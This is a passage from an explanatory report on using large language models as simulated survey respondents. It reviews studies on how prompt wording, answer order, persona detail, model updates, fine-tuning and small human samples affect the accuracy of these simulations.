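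None of the nine models reproduced all five human habits, and all of them changed their answers significantly when the questions contained misspellings. The largest Llama 2 base model was the most human-like, but misspellings still shifted its answers on the questions for three of the five habits. Models that developers had trained further on human preferences reacted less than base models to the changes that affect people, but more to misspellings. Where misspellings had a significant effect on both kinds of model, the effect was on average 81 percent larger in the preference-trained ones.

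How well a model matched human opinion also did not indicate how human-like its reactions were. So a company that has checked its silicon sample's percentages against a real survey can't assume that the sample is suitable for testing question wordings, even though researchers have recommended silicon samples for this.

The study has some weaknesses. It tested models from 2023 or earlier and gave them no personas. Tjuatja and colleagues relied on earlier experiments for human responses and did not ask people both versions of these questions. Some of the misspelled versions scrambled every letter except the first and last in longer words, which might well confuse some respondents. But the results count against the defence that models are sensitive to wording only because people are.

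### The order of the attributes

A model can also react to the persona description, which real respondents never see. Shor and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 survey participants and put the facts in 100 different random orders, without changing the wording. The table shows support for five of the 30 policies.

| | Average | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
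| Abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 31% | 21% | 41% | 4.0 points |
| Reducing police spending | 45% | 36% | 52% | 3.4 points |
| Joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 52% | 44% | 58% | 2.8 points |
| Background checks for gun buyers | 92% | 86% | 98% | 2.2 points |
| More border patrols | 35% | 32% | 38% | 1.3 points |

The highest and lowest figures differed by at least 10 points for 13 of the 30 policies. For police spending and the trade agreement, the order of the facts determined whether a majority was in favour.

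A researcher who uses a single order would typically get a result closer to the average than these extremes. A typical order gave a result about 4 points from the average on the abortion question and about 2 points from it on the median question.

The researchers did not report repeat runs with the same order, so some of this variation may be random. If each of the 200 answers on the abortion question were an independent random draw, the standard deviation would be at most √(0.306 × 0.694 / 200), or 3.3 points. It was 4.0, so the order almost certainly had an effect. The standard deviation also exceeds this limit for background checks, mental health funding and abortion to save the mother's life. For the other 26 policies, random variation alone could in principle explain the results.

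A human sample could not show this effect, because a real person's age and party have no order. The nearest equivalent is a survey that asks about party before policy, which may remind people of their party's position.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo may handle attribute order better. The large study of over-determination doesn't show whether they do, because Suchecki and Florès kept the order of both the attributes and the answer options fixed.

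### The wording of the persona

Researchers describe the same person in many ways. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 papers and found three common formats: a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about herself. Researchers also signalled race and gender with a name such as "Ms. Garcia", an ordinary description or labelled categories. The team tested all nine combinations on five open models.

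The effect on survey answers was modest. The team measured the distance between each model's answers to 100 Pew questions and the real group's answers. Random answers scored 0.25. With ordinary descriptions, the best model, OLMo-2-7B, averaged 0.14 with a direct instruction and 0.12 in the interview format. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the larger models, did worse than random.

The effect on free text was sometimes very large. All the prompts were in English, but when the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had to describe itself after the prompt "Think of a Hispanic woman" or an equivalent, about 99 percent of its replies were mainly in another language, compared with none in the interview format.

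Some differences between answers to the nine prompts come from the information in the prompts rather than from brittleness, because a name and a label can tell a model different things. A surname only hints at someone's ethnicity, and the models treated some surnames common among Black Americans as French. Comparing the three formats is a better test of brittleness, because they state the same facts.

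Wording matters most when a company uses a silicon sample to choose between two options, such as two advertisements. If the wording favours one advertisement, the company may choose the wrong one, though the comparison is unaffected if both scores rise equally. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated personas answer differently when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning, and proposes a statistical test that accounts for this.

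Adding personas does not reduce the error from wording, because they all share the same wording. Suppose results vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a company simulates 10,000 people using one wording. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.5 points and a margin of error of 1 point. Including the effect of wording raises the standard error to √(4² + 0.5²), or about 4 points, and the margin to about 8. Pollsters can check for this problem in human surveys by giving different wordings to random parts of the sample.

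### The order of the answer options

Some models choose an option largely because of its position or label. Suppose a model picks option A 80 percent of the time, whatever the question. Support then appears to be 80 percent when "yes" is option A and 20 percent when "no" is option A. Averaging over both orders gives 50 percent, but this isn't evidence of an evenly divided public, because the model's answers don't depend on the content of the question.

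In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, on subjects such as health insurance, education and income. They recorded the probability of each answer and repeated the questions with the options in different orders. All the models showed a substantial bias for or against the option labelled A. The bias persisted when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions in the list, so it differs from people's preference for the first option.

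Averaging over the different orders of the answer options removed most of the apparent signal, and the base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census results. Even GPT-4, which did best, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions.

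This finding may also explain why models seem to represent some groups better than others. If a model's answers are close to 50–50 on every question, they will best match those of whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in several opinion surveys too. Earlier research had found that base models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on low incomes, and these were the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

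However, the main tests used no personas. A question about sex or health insurance has no correct answer for a model that hasn't been told who it is, so giving each option equal probability is not obviously a mistake. The results are therefore stronger evidence against treating a model's own answers as opinions than against silicon samples.

Some evidence suggests that the problem remains when models have personas. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the answer scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The effect was similar in a version of the model trained to represent particular groups, so the researchers attribute it to the underlying model, Phi-3-mini, rather than the persona prompt. They also suggest that the model's small size may be the cause. The 2026 results for Haiku and Sonnet show that larger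 models are affected too, though most of their answers stayed the same.

### The model's version and the date

A silicon sample can change even if the prompt stays the same, because the supplier may change the model. A team of political scientists documented this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. They built personas from 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. Each persona rated 16 groups, such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team collected 30 ratings of each group per persona, about 3.6 million in all.

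The model's average ratings put the groups in roughly the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average, though this is a loose standard when people's ratings vary widely. But the simulated ratings varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups. The model also exaggerated hostility between the parties, with errors of 10 to 20 points in some ratings by Democrats and Republicans.

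The simulated data reproduced the relations between variables less accurately. The team used regression to estimate how traits such as age, income and party affected the ratings. In the simulated data, 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a third of those, or about 15 percent of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign.

Such errors could badly mislead someone planning a real survey. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people to interview to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the spread of people's ratings and the size of the rise. In GPT-3.5 Turbo's data, the spread was about half as large as in the human data, and the rise was about 60 percent larger. Using the model's data, the researcher would calculate that 33 people are enough for a 99 percent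 chance of detecting the rise, when the human data imply that about 300 are needed.

The team then ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The differences between the April and June ratings were small enough to be random variation. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. The correct results could not have changed, because the human participants had given their answers in 2016 and 2020. The team could not determine the cause because OpenAI does not publish the details of its updates.

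Shor and colleagues note that later research has generally cited this study as evidence that models get toplines right. Researchers can now often request a dated version of a model, which prevents unannounced changes while the supplier keeps that version available. In 2023, OpenAI's promise to keep the old version available covered less than three months.

### Many defensible settings, many results

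Researchers have to make many of these choices at once, and most of the options are defensible. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices affect the results. He simulated 85 real people who had completed two psychological questionnaires, one on whether they believe people get what they deserve and one on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. He tested 252 combinations of settings, varying the model (from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini), its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and whether the model answered the items together or separately.

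Among the real people, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One combination, using GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, came very close with 0.24. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduced the correlation to 0.00, and raising it to 1.5 gave −0.18. Random variation between runs can't explain most of the range, because the range was just as wide among the combinations with a temperature of zero.

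Some of this variation isn't strictly brittleness, because a better model or a more detailed persona should give better answers. But researchers who can't tell in advance which settings are right could get almost any result, including the one they hoped for.

No combination was best on every measure. Combinations that ranked individuals more accurately on the first questionnaire tended to estimate the correlation between the two questionnaires less accurately. More demographic detail improved the ranking of individuals, but the seven combinations that estimated the correlation most reliably used little or no demographic information, so they could hardly have succeeded by simulating particular people.

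The human correlation is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split these participants into two halves, the halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26, so a second small human sample would have been hardly more reliable than a typical silicon sample.

Cummins's second study, which used 500 people, is more convincing. It repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of how well GPT-3 reproduced the associations between survey questions. Cummins tried 66 combinations of settings, of which 53 produced enough usable answers. The correlation between the human and simulated associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. For the original GPT-3 data, it was 0.72.

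The original result was better than most of the alternatives, but not the best. GPT-3 estimated the strength of the associations more accurately than any of the new combinations, with an average error of 0.05 compared with 0.08 to 0.19. The newer models did not do better overall, and some combinations failed because the model refused to guess a person's race, gender or age.

The best combination in this study used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5 with a full profile. In the first study, the same model and temperature with full demographic information did worse than about three quarters of the combinations at estimating the correlation between questionnaires. Settings that work well for one survey may work badly for another.

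Cummins also tested whether researchers could choose the best settings using half of the human data and then rely on them for the other half. This worked fairly well in the larger study, where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. In the smaller study, the chosen settings gave a correlation of 0.17 in the first half, the same as in the human data. In the second half, they gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.36.

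### How stereotyping could make a sample brittle

Stereotyping may be one cause of brittleness. Suppose the facts in a persona add up to a score z, which is positive if they favour "yes" and negative if they favour "no". The chance of a "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−kz))

The number k sets how strongly the score determines the answer. People with the same score often disagree when k is 1, but nearly all give the same answer when k is 35.

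Suppose a group has a score of 0.2, and moving one fact to a different place in the prompt gives it slightly less weight and lowers the score to −0.2. With k at 1, support falls from 55 to 45 percent. With k at 35, it falls from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, so nearly everyone in the group switches. Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B does produce such extreme probabilities, giving a single option more than 99.9 percent in 88 percent of cases.

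The effect on the topline depends on how many personas score close to zero. If 80 out of 200 personas score 0.2 because the model considers little except their party, they all switch and the topline moves by 40 points. If their scores are instead spread evenly between −2 and 2, only about 8 switch and the topline moves by 4 points. A model that relies too heavily on party would therefore be more brittle than one that also uses facts that vary among party members.

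This explanation is an inference that none of these studies tested, but some results fit it. Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer on nearly 99 percent of repeat runs but changed almost 10 percent of its answers when the options were reversed. A model with a high k could behave this way. Preference training, which may make answers more uniform, also made models more sensitive to misspellings.

Other results suggest that stereotyping is at most part of the cause. The bias involving option A was about as strong in base models as in tuned ones, even though other research has found that base models make groups too similar. Even on the most sensitive question in the attribute-order test, a typical order moved the topline by the equivalent of 8 of the 200 personas, far fewer than a whole party. Researchers could test the explanation by recording which personas change their answers when the order changes.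 If stereotyping is responsible, personas from the same party should tend to switch together and in the same direction.

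## Whether richer personas, retraining or other ways of asking help

If a model relies too heavily on political party because the persona contains little else, an obvious remedy is to add more detail about the person. Researchers have also retrained models on survey answers, changed how they ask the questions, and combined simulated answers with a small human sample. These remedies address different faults. More detail should restore individual differences and weaken stereotypes. Adding a human sample can correct a biased average, but it doesn't make any simulated person more realistic.

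### Two-hour interviews

The best results for rich personas come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026). An AI voice interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the same people completed surveys and behavioural experiments. The researchers then gave a model different kinds of information about each person and had it predict answers it had not seen.

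The table shows how often the predictions matched people's answers to the General Social Survey. The last column divides each figure by 79.5 percent, which is how often people gave the same answer when they retook the survey two weeks later.

| Information about the person | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
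| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

The interview's relative score of 87 percent corresponds to only 69 correct predictions out of 100, including those the model gets right by knowing common answers. Demographic facts alone score 76 percent, so a better measure of what the interview adds is how much it closes the gap in accuracy between demographics and people's own consistency. The interview closes 9.0 points of that 19.1-point gap, or 47 percent. The interview and survey answers together close 65 percent.

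A model can also score above 100 percent. Suppose each person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time. Two answers from the same person agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90 percent of the time and score 90/82, or about 110 percent.

Park and colleagues also measured eight distortions in the whole sample, including too little variation, answers that correlate too strongly, and opinions that fall along a single dimension. Giving the model both the interview and survey answers closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between the demographic simulation and the real participants. Rich personas reduce the main faults of silicon samples, but about half of the typical distortion remains.

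The extra information also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of choices in economic games with real payoffs, where the simulated people remained too rational. Survey answers worked as well as interviews for predicting responses to the General Social Survey, so a company that already has a long record of someone's answers may gain little from interviewing them for two hours.

### Digital twins in 19 new studies

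The results were much weaker when researchers gave digital twins unfamiliar tasks. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with a panel of Americans who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. The studies covered subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and sharing misinformation, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, acted as each person's twin, answering the same study questions with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers preregistered the studies, publishing their plans and the 164 outcomes they would measure before collecting the data.

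They scored individual accuracy by dividing the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
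|---|---|---|
| None (random answers without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (GPT-4.1 without a persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than personas given 14 demographic facts, and the difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people by score. Peng and colleagues show how accuracy can stay the same while the correlation improves, using two people who rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4. If demographic personas predict 3 for both and full twins predict 3 and 5, every prediction is off by 1 point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

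Other settings made little difference. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models and different temperatures, and the highest average correlation was 0.232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

The twins' averages also differed from the human ones by 0.352 standard deviations. A random sample of eight to ten people would typically be about as far off, because the average of n randomly chosen people has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations.

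The paper names five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation, which means the twins varied too little from one another. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second is stereotyping. The full twins' answers were closer to the answers of twins given only demographic facts than to the real people's answers. This is weak evidence, because both kinds of twin came from the same model and would share its general biases even if neither relied too much on demographics.

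The twins were more accurate for some groups, such as people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics, which is called representation bias. They also had ideological biases in favour of people and technology. Compared with those of their human counterparts, the twins' answers showed more trust in others, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, and more acceptance of algorithms that choose whom to hire.

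The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins' answers reflected facts that the participants did not know and avoided some common errors of judgement. One exception was the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training text described the classic experiment. A company that validates its twins on famous experiments may therefore be testing what the model has memorised.

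### How both results can hold

Much of the gap between an 87 percent score and a correlation of 0.20 comes from how researchers calculate the figures. Earlier work on the same panel of 500-question twins reported that they reached 88 percent of people's own consistency on held-out questions. So twins of this kind can score high relative to people's own consistency and still correlate weakly with people in new studies.

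The choice of correlation also matters. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team had reported a much higher correlation, but had calculated it across questions for each person. Their own figure compares people on one question at a time. Suppose three people rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and a model gives all of them the same answers:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Model, for everyone |
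|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty is important | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Taxes are too high | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Shoplifting is acceptable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across the three questions, the model's answers correlate with Ana's at 0.96, with Ben's at 1.00 and with Cleo's at 0.96, because nearly everyone values honesty more than shoplifting. But the model's answers don't predict differences between people at all, such as Cleo minding taxes more than Ana does. Most social scientists and marketers want to predict these differences, such as who is likelier to buy a product or support a party.

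Scoring cannot fully explain why rich information raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points over demographics in the interview study but hardly at all in the 19 new studies. The difference probably also depends on how closely the known answers relate to the new questions. The General Social Survey covers religion, politics, family and work, which people are likely to discuss in a long interview about their lives. A personality test is much less useful for predicting whether someone will share a particular news article. In the interview study, rich personas did not help with economic games either, which fits this explanation.

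Some of the new outcomes are also hard to predict. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on up to 650 people's answers to each outcome. Even with everyone's full record of earlier answers, it reached a correlation below 0.29. The twins' correlation of 0.20 is therefore closer to the practical limit than it seems. Without seeing any answers to the question being predicted, the twins matched an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people's answers to it. This is a real achievement, although the twins still don't closely reproduce individuals' answers.

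### Choosing which earlier answers to show

Much of a long record is irrelevant to any one question, so another approach is to search it for the most useful answers. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They built personas from people's answers before 2023 and had three models, including GPT-5.4, predict those people's later answers.

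The simplest personas contained 34 background facts. Others added a summary of the person's earlier answers, and the richest also included the individual answers most closely related to the new questions. The researchers selected those answers either by matching words or by comparing embeddings, which represent meaning. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questionnaires. The distance measures how much the simulated and real percentages differ for each question, and 0 means they are identical.

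| Information about the person | Answers matched | Distance from the real percentages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and answers with related words | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| Background, summary and answers with related meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Giving the model personas greatly improved the percentages, but the model matched only about 5 more answers in every 100 than it did without any information. Most of the improvement in the percentages came from background facts alone. Retrieving related answers helped further, and mattered more than which of the three models was used.

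The personas did not reproduce the types of people in the sample. The researchers grouped the real and simulated participants separately by the similarity of their answers, then compared the two groupings on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.000 with every kind of persona, and the best score for any model was 0.133. A company could not rely on these personas to identify types of customers.

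Jia and colleagues found that how much people disagreed on a question best predicted whether a persona's answer would match a real person's. Personas did best where most people gave the same answer. But if 90 percent of people choose one option, always guessing that option is right 90 percent of the time without any persona, so personas are least needed on some of the questions where they look most reliable.

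Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups and household types. The Dutch comparison did not cover income or education, so it doesn't contradict the bias towards richer and better-educated people in the American twins. The researchers also favoured participants with long records, so the personas might do worse for people who answer surveys less often.

### Personas that a model writes

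Having a model invent a persona's details is cheaper than collecting rich human data, but the invented details add no information about real people. They also let the model's biases enter twice, first when it writes the persona and again when it answers.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, a 2025 paper by Ang Li, Haozhe Chen and colleagues, compared personas based mainly on census data with personas to which a model had added increasing amounts of detail. In simulations of American presidential elections, the results moved further to the left as the model added more detail. A likely reason is that a model asked to describe a person tends to write about someone caring, hopeful and involved in the community, which makes liberal answers more probable. A researcher who reads a few of these descriptions may find each one plausible and not notice that the population as a whole is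 skewed.

In a later test, model-written personas usually, but not always, made estimates less accurate. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, from October 2026, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, to estimate how groups such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49 had answered five American surveys. On four of the five, 30 invented personas per group gave less accurate percentages than a prompt that named only the group. On the fifth, the personas slightly reduced the error, from 20.4 points to 19.1.

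### Personas from reviews and shopping records

In the same study, the researchers tested whether records of what people do could replace interviews. The model wrote personas from anonymised film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys. It also guessed each person's demographics to assign the persona to a group. The table shows the average error on the General Social Survey, measured as total variation distance.

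| Information in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 16.9 points |
| The group's name only, such as "male" | 15.1 points |
| Personas invented by the model | 16.0 points |
| Personas from film reviews | 16.9 points |
| Personas from shopping histories | 16.3 points |
| Personas from another opinion survey | 16.7 points |
| The same, with people's true demographics used to assign them | 15.4 points |

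A persona built from someone's film reviews was no more useful than no persona. One problem is that a taste for horror films reveals little about a person's view of the courts. Another is that the model often guessed people's demographics wrongly and put their personas in the wrong groups. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women support a policy, a group of "men" in which a fifth are women will show 56 percent support. Assigning personas to groups by people's true demographics removed much of the excess error in the table and reduced the error in every comparison where the researchers could test it.

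Personas built from the target survey itself did better. The researchers gave each persona a person's true demographics and 80 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey, then tested it on the remaining questions. Across three splits of the questions, the error was 11.1, 13.9 and 15.3 points, compared with 13.1, 14.7 and 16.9 when the prompt named only the group. The improvement was small but consistent, and it appeared only when the personas included answers to at least 40 percent of the questions. This again suggests that closely related answers help most. It also limits the savings, because real people must first answer much of the survey.

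### Asking for percentages instead of answers

Some faults come from how the question is asked, not from a lack of information. Instruction-tuned models can often describe a spread of opinion even when the answers they give one at a time don't reproduce it, so the remedy is to ask them for the whole distribution.

According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto compared three ways to measure how a model's answers are distributed: percentages the model wrote out, its internal probabilities for each option, and counts of its repeated answers. The written percentages were consistently closest to the human results. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* adopted written percentages after a pilot study.

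This method addresses the loss of disagreement within groups, but only one question at a time. Suppose a model correctly states that 60 percent of a group supports a carbon tax and 60 percent supports cheaper buses. The share that supports both could be anything from 20 to 60 percent. If the researcher draws the two answers independently, the simulated share will be 36 percent regardless of the true one. A researcher who wants simulated individuals must therefore find another way to connect each person's answers. In Kumagae and Kaneko's test, independent draws covered real people less well than methods that kept the links between opinions.

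Asking for percentages also cannot correct a model's wrong estimate of a group's opinions. If the model estimates that 80 percent of pensioners oppose a tax that only half of them oppose, it will report 80 percent. Verasight's pipeline, which asked for distributions, still made Democrats' and Republicans' answers too similar.

### One call or many

Putting the whole questionnaire into a single call is cheaper than sending a few questions at a time, but it lets earlier answers influence later ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, from August 2026, compared the two methods using GPT-5.4 and the profiles of 2,012 people in Singapore. Each profile contained 14 demographic facts, and the model answered 30 times per profile with each method. The questions were about immigration and whether acts such as divorce, theft and euthanasia are ever justifiable.

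| | Separate calls ("slow") | Single call ("fast") |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in human standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Share of the human standard deviation retained | 24% | 23% |
| Similarity of associations between answers to the human ones, immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| The same, ethics | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |

The single call did as well or slightly better on nearly every measure, at half the price. But it did not fix flattening. In both modes, the simulated answers varied far less than those of real people. On seven of the 19 ethical questions, including those on theft and bribery, practically every simulated person gave the lowest possible rating in both modes. Real Singaporeans mostly condemned these acts too, but not unanimously.

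The comparison is also a weaker test of the influence of earlier answers than it seems, because the slow mode still sent the eight immigration questions together. The fast mode showed one sign of such influence. Among real people, opinions of casual sex and of sex before marriage were associated at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The association was 0.57 with separate calls and 0.88 with a single call, as if the model had largely copied one answer from the other. Researchers who study how opinions fit together should check for this before choosing the fast mode.

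### Retraining on survey answers

Unlike the methods so far, fine-tuning retrains the model itself, adjusting its parameters so that its answers are closer to those in real survey data. In principle this could undo some of the damage from instruction tuning and teach the model how strongly a trait predicts an opinion. Fine-tuning is useful for silicon samples only if the improvement carries over to people, groups or questions outside the training data.

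The gains from retraining seem to carry over best to new people. Park and colleagues trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It then matched 75.2 percent of answers on the General Social Survey, compared with 72.8 percent for the best model without this training, and closed a median of 69.3 percent of the distortion gap instead of 53.5 percent. This is the strongest result for any remedy that aims to simulate individuals. But the method requires asking some people the target questions first, so it can extend a survey to more people, not replace it. Even this model remained too rational in economic games.

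New questions are harder. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the 500-question panel and tested it in the 19 new studies, it did no better overall than the ordinary version. They also tried Centaur, which other researchers had trained on human behaviour in psychological experiments. It did worse than GPT, perhaps partly because it is built on an older Llama model.

New groups can be even harder to simulate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested two small models on how people rate the importance of God in their lives, from 1 to 10. The researchers built 63 personas from country, sex, age and education. For each model, they picked the five personas with the least accurate answers and trained the model on such people's answers to other survey questions, excluding any about religion.

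The five personas for Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, were all American. Before training, its simulated answers were about 3.1 steps from the real ones on the ten-point scale, measured by how far answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Training reduced this distance by 17 percent, to 2.6 steps. The answers improved for all five personas, although the training included no questions about religion.

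The training also changed the answers of personas outside the training set. Errors fell by 10 percent for people in Slovakia, whose average rating is close to Americans', but rose by 50 percent for people in China, where about half the population gives the lowest rating. Bielik's five least accurate personas were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards. The average change across all personas outside the training set was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the larger errors for China.

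The researchers conclude that Bielik learned cultural patterns that transfer between questions. A simpler explanation is that it learned to give higher ratings to everyone. Of the 12 American personas that were not in the training data, six improved and six got worse, whereas one would expect more to improve if the model had learned how Americans think. Training the second model, Qwen3-4B, on five Chinese personas made four of them less accurate, which is another reason for caution.

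The training method may be partly to blame. The researchers treated only each group's most common answer as correct, which rewards a model for ignoring less common answers. Training on the percentage of people who gave each answer would avoid this. Training a separate set of added parameters for each group could also prevent a correction for Americans from changing the model's answers for Chinese people. According to the same paper, an earlier project called CultureLLM did this for different cultures, using questions from the World Values Survey. It improved results on tasks such as detecting offensive language, but this doesn't show that the models would answer surveys more accurately.

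### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

The last remedy is to measure the bias in simulated answers without trying to remove it from the model. In a 2025 article, *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon propose combining a small number of human answers with a large number of simulated ones. The method relies on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that uses a model's predictions to make an estimate more precise without assuming that those predictions are correct.

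A researcher surveys a random sample of real people and has the model simulate each of them. The model also simulates a much larger set of profiles from the same population, with the same prompt. The estimate is

Estimate = H + w × (S_all − S_humans)

H is the average human answer, S_all is the average simulated answer across the large set, and S_humans is the average simulated answer for the people who took the survey. The weight w determines how much the simulation counts.

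Suppose that 52 percent of 500 real people support a policy. The model predicts 68 percent support among those 500 and 70 percent among 10,000 other profiles. With w = 1, the estimate is 52 + (70 − 68) = 54 percent. The model overestimates support among the 500 real people by 16 points, so the method subtracts 16 points from the 70 percent it predicts for the other profiles.

Biased simulations don't bias the estimate, because the bias appears in both simulated averages and cancels. If the model were another 20 points too favourable to the policy, the two figures would be 88 and 90, and the estimate would still be 54 percent. Over many repeated surveys, S_all and S_humans would be equal on average, since both describe random samples of the same population, so the estimate would equal the true figure on average, however poor the model was. The same cancellation protects against brittleness,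 because if reordering the persona's attributes raises one simulated figure, it raises the other too.

However, the method does not guarantee a more precise estimate. With w = 1, a poor simulation adds noise. If simulated answers correlate with real ones at only 0.20, the margin of error in this example is about 5.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the 500 human answers alone. The researcher should then give the simulation less weight. The best weight here, about 0.2, gives an estimate of 52.4 percent and a margin of 4.3 points.

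The possible gain depends on the correlation r between people's answers and their simulated answers. With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n human answers are worth as much as

n / (1 − r²)

human answers without a simulation. The table applies this formula to 500 people.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.20, as for the digital twins in the 19 new studies | 521 |
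| 0.28, as for Gemini's personas in the European Social Survey | 543 |
| 0.50 | 667 |
| 0.70 | 980 |

Given the correlations researchers have found between simulated and real answers on most attitudes, adding thousands of simulated respondents to a human sample improves the estimate only as much as adding a few dozen real ones. The gain could be large for votes, because party affiliation predicts them well. Simulated answers improve the estimate only if they capture how people differ from one another. Getting the overall result right adds almost nothing, because the human sample already corrects it.

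The predictions could also come from a statistical model. The twins did about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, so a researcher with 500 human answers might gain more by training such a model on some of them and applying the formula to the rest. A language model's advantage is that it can make predictions before anyone has answered.

The correction also depends on the quality of the human sample. If the 500 people come from an opt-in panel that differs from the population, their bias stays in the estimate. Correcting the overall estimate also doesn't correct the subgroup estimates, because the model may be 16 points too high on average but 30 points too high for one group. The researcher has to correct each group using its own members. In a sample of 500, a group that makes up 3 percent of the population has about 15 people. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.20,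 adding the simulation would make those 15 people about as informative as 16.
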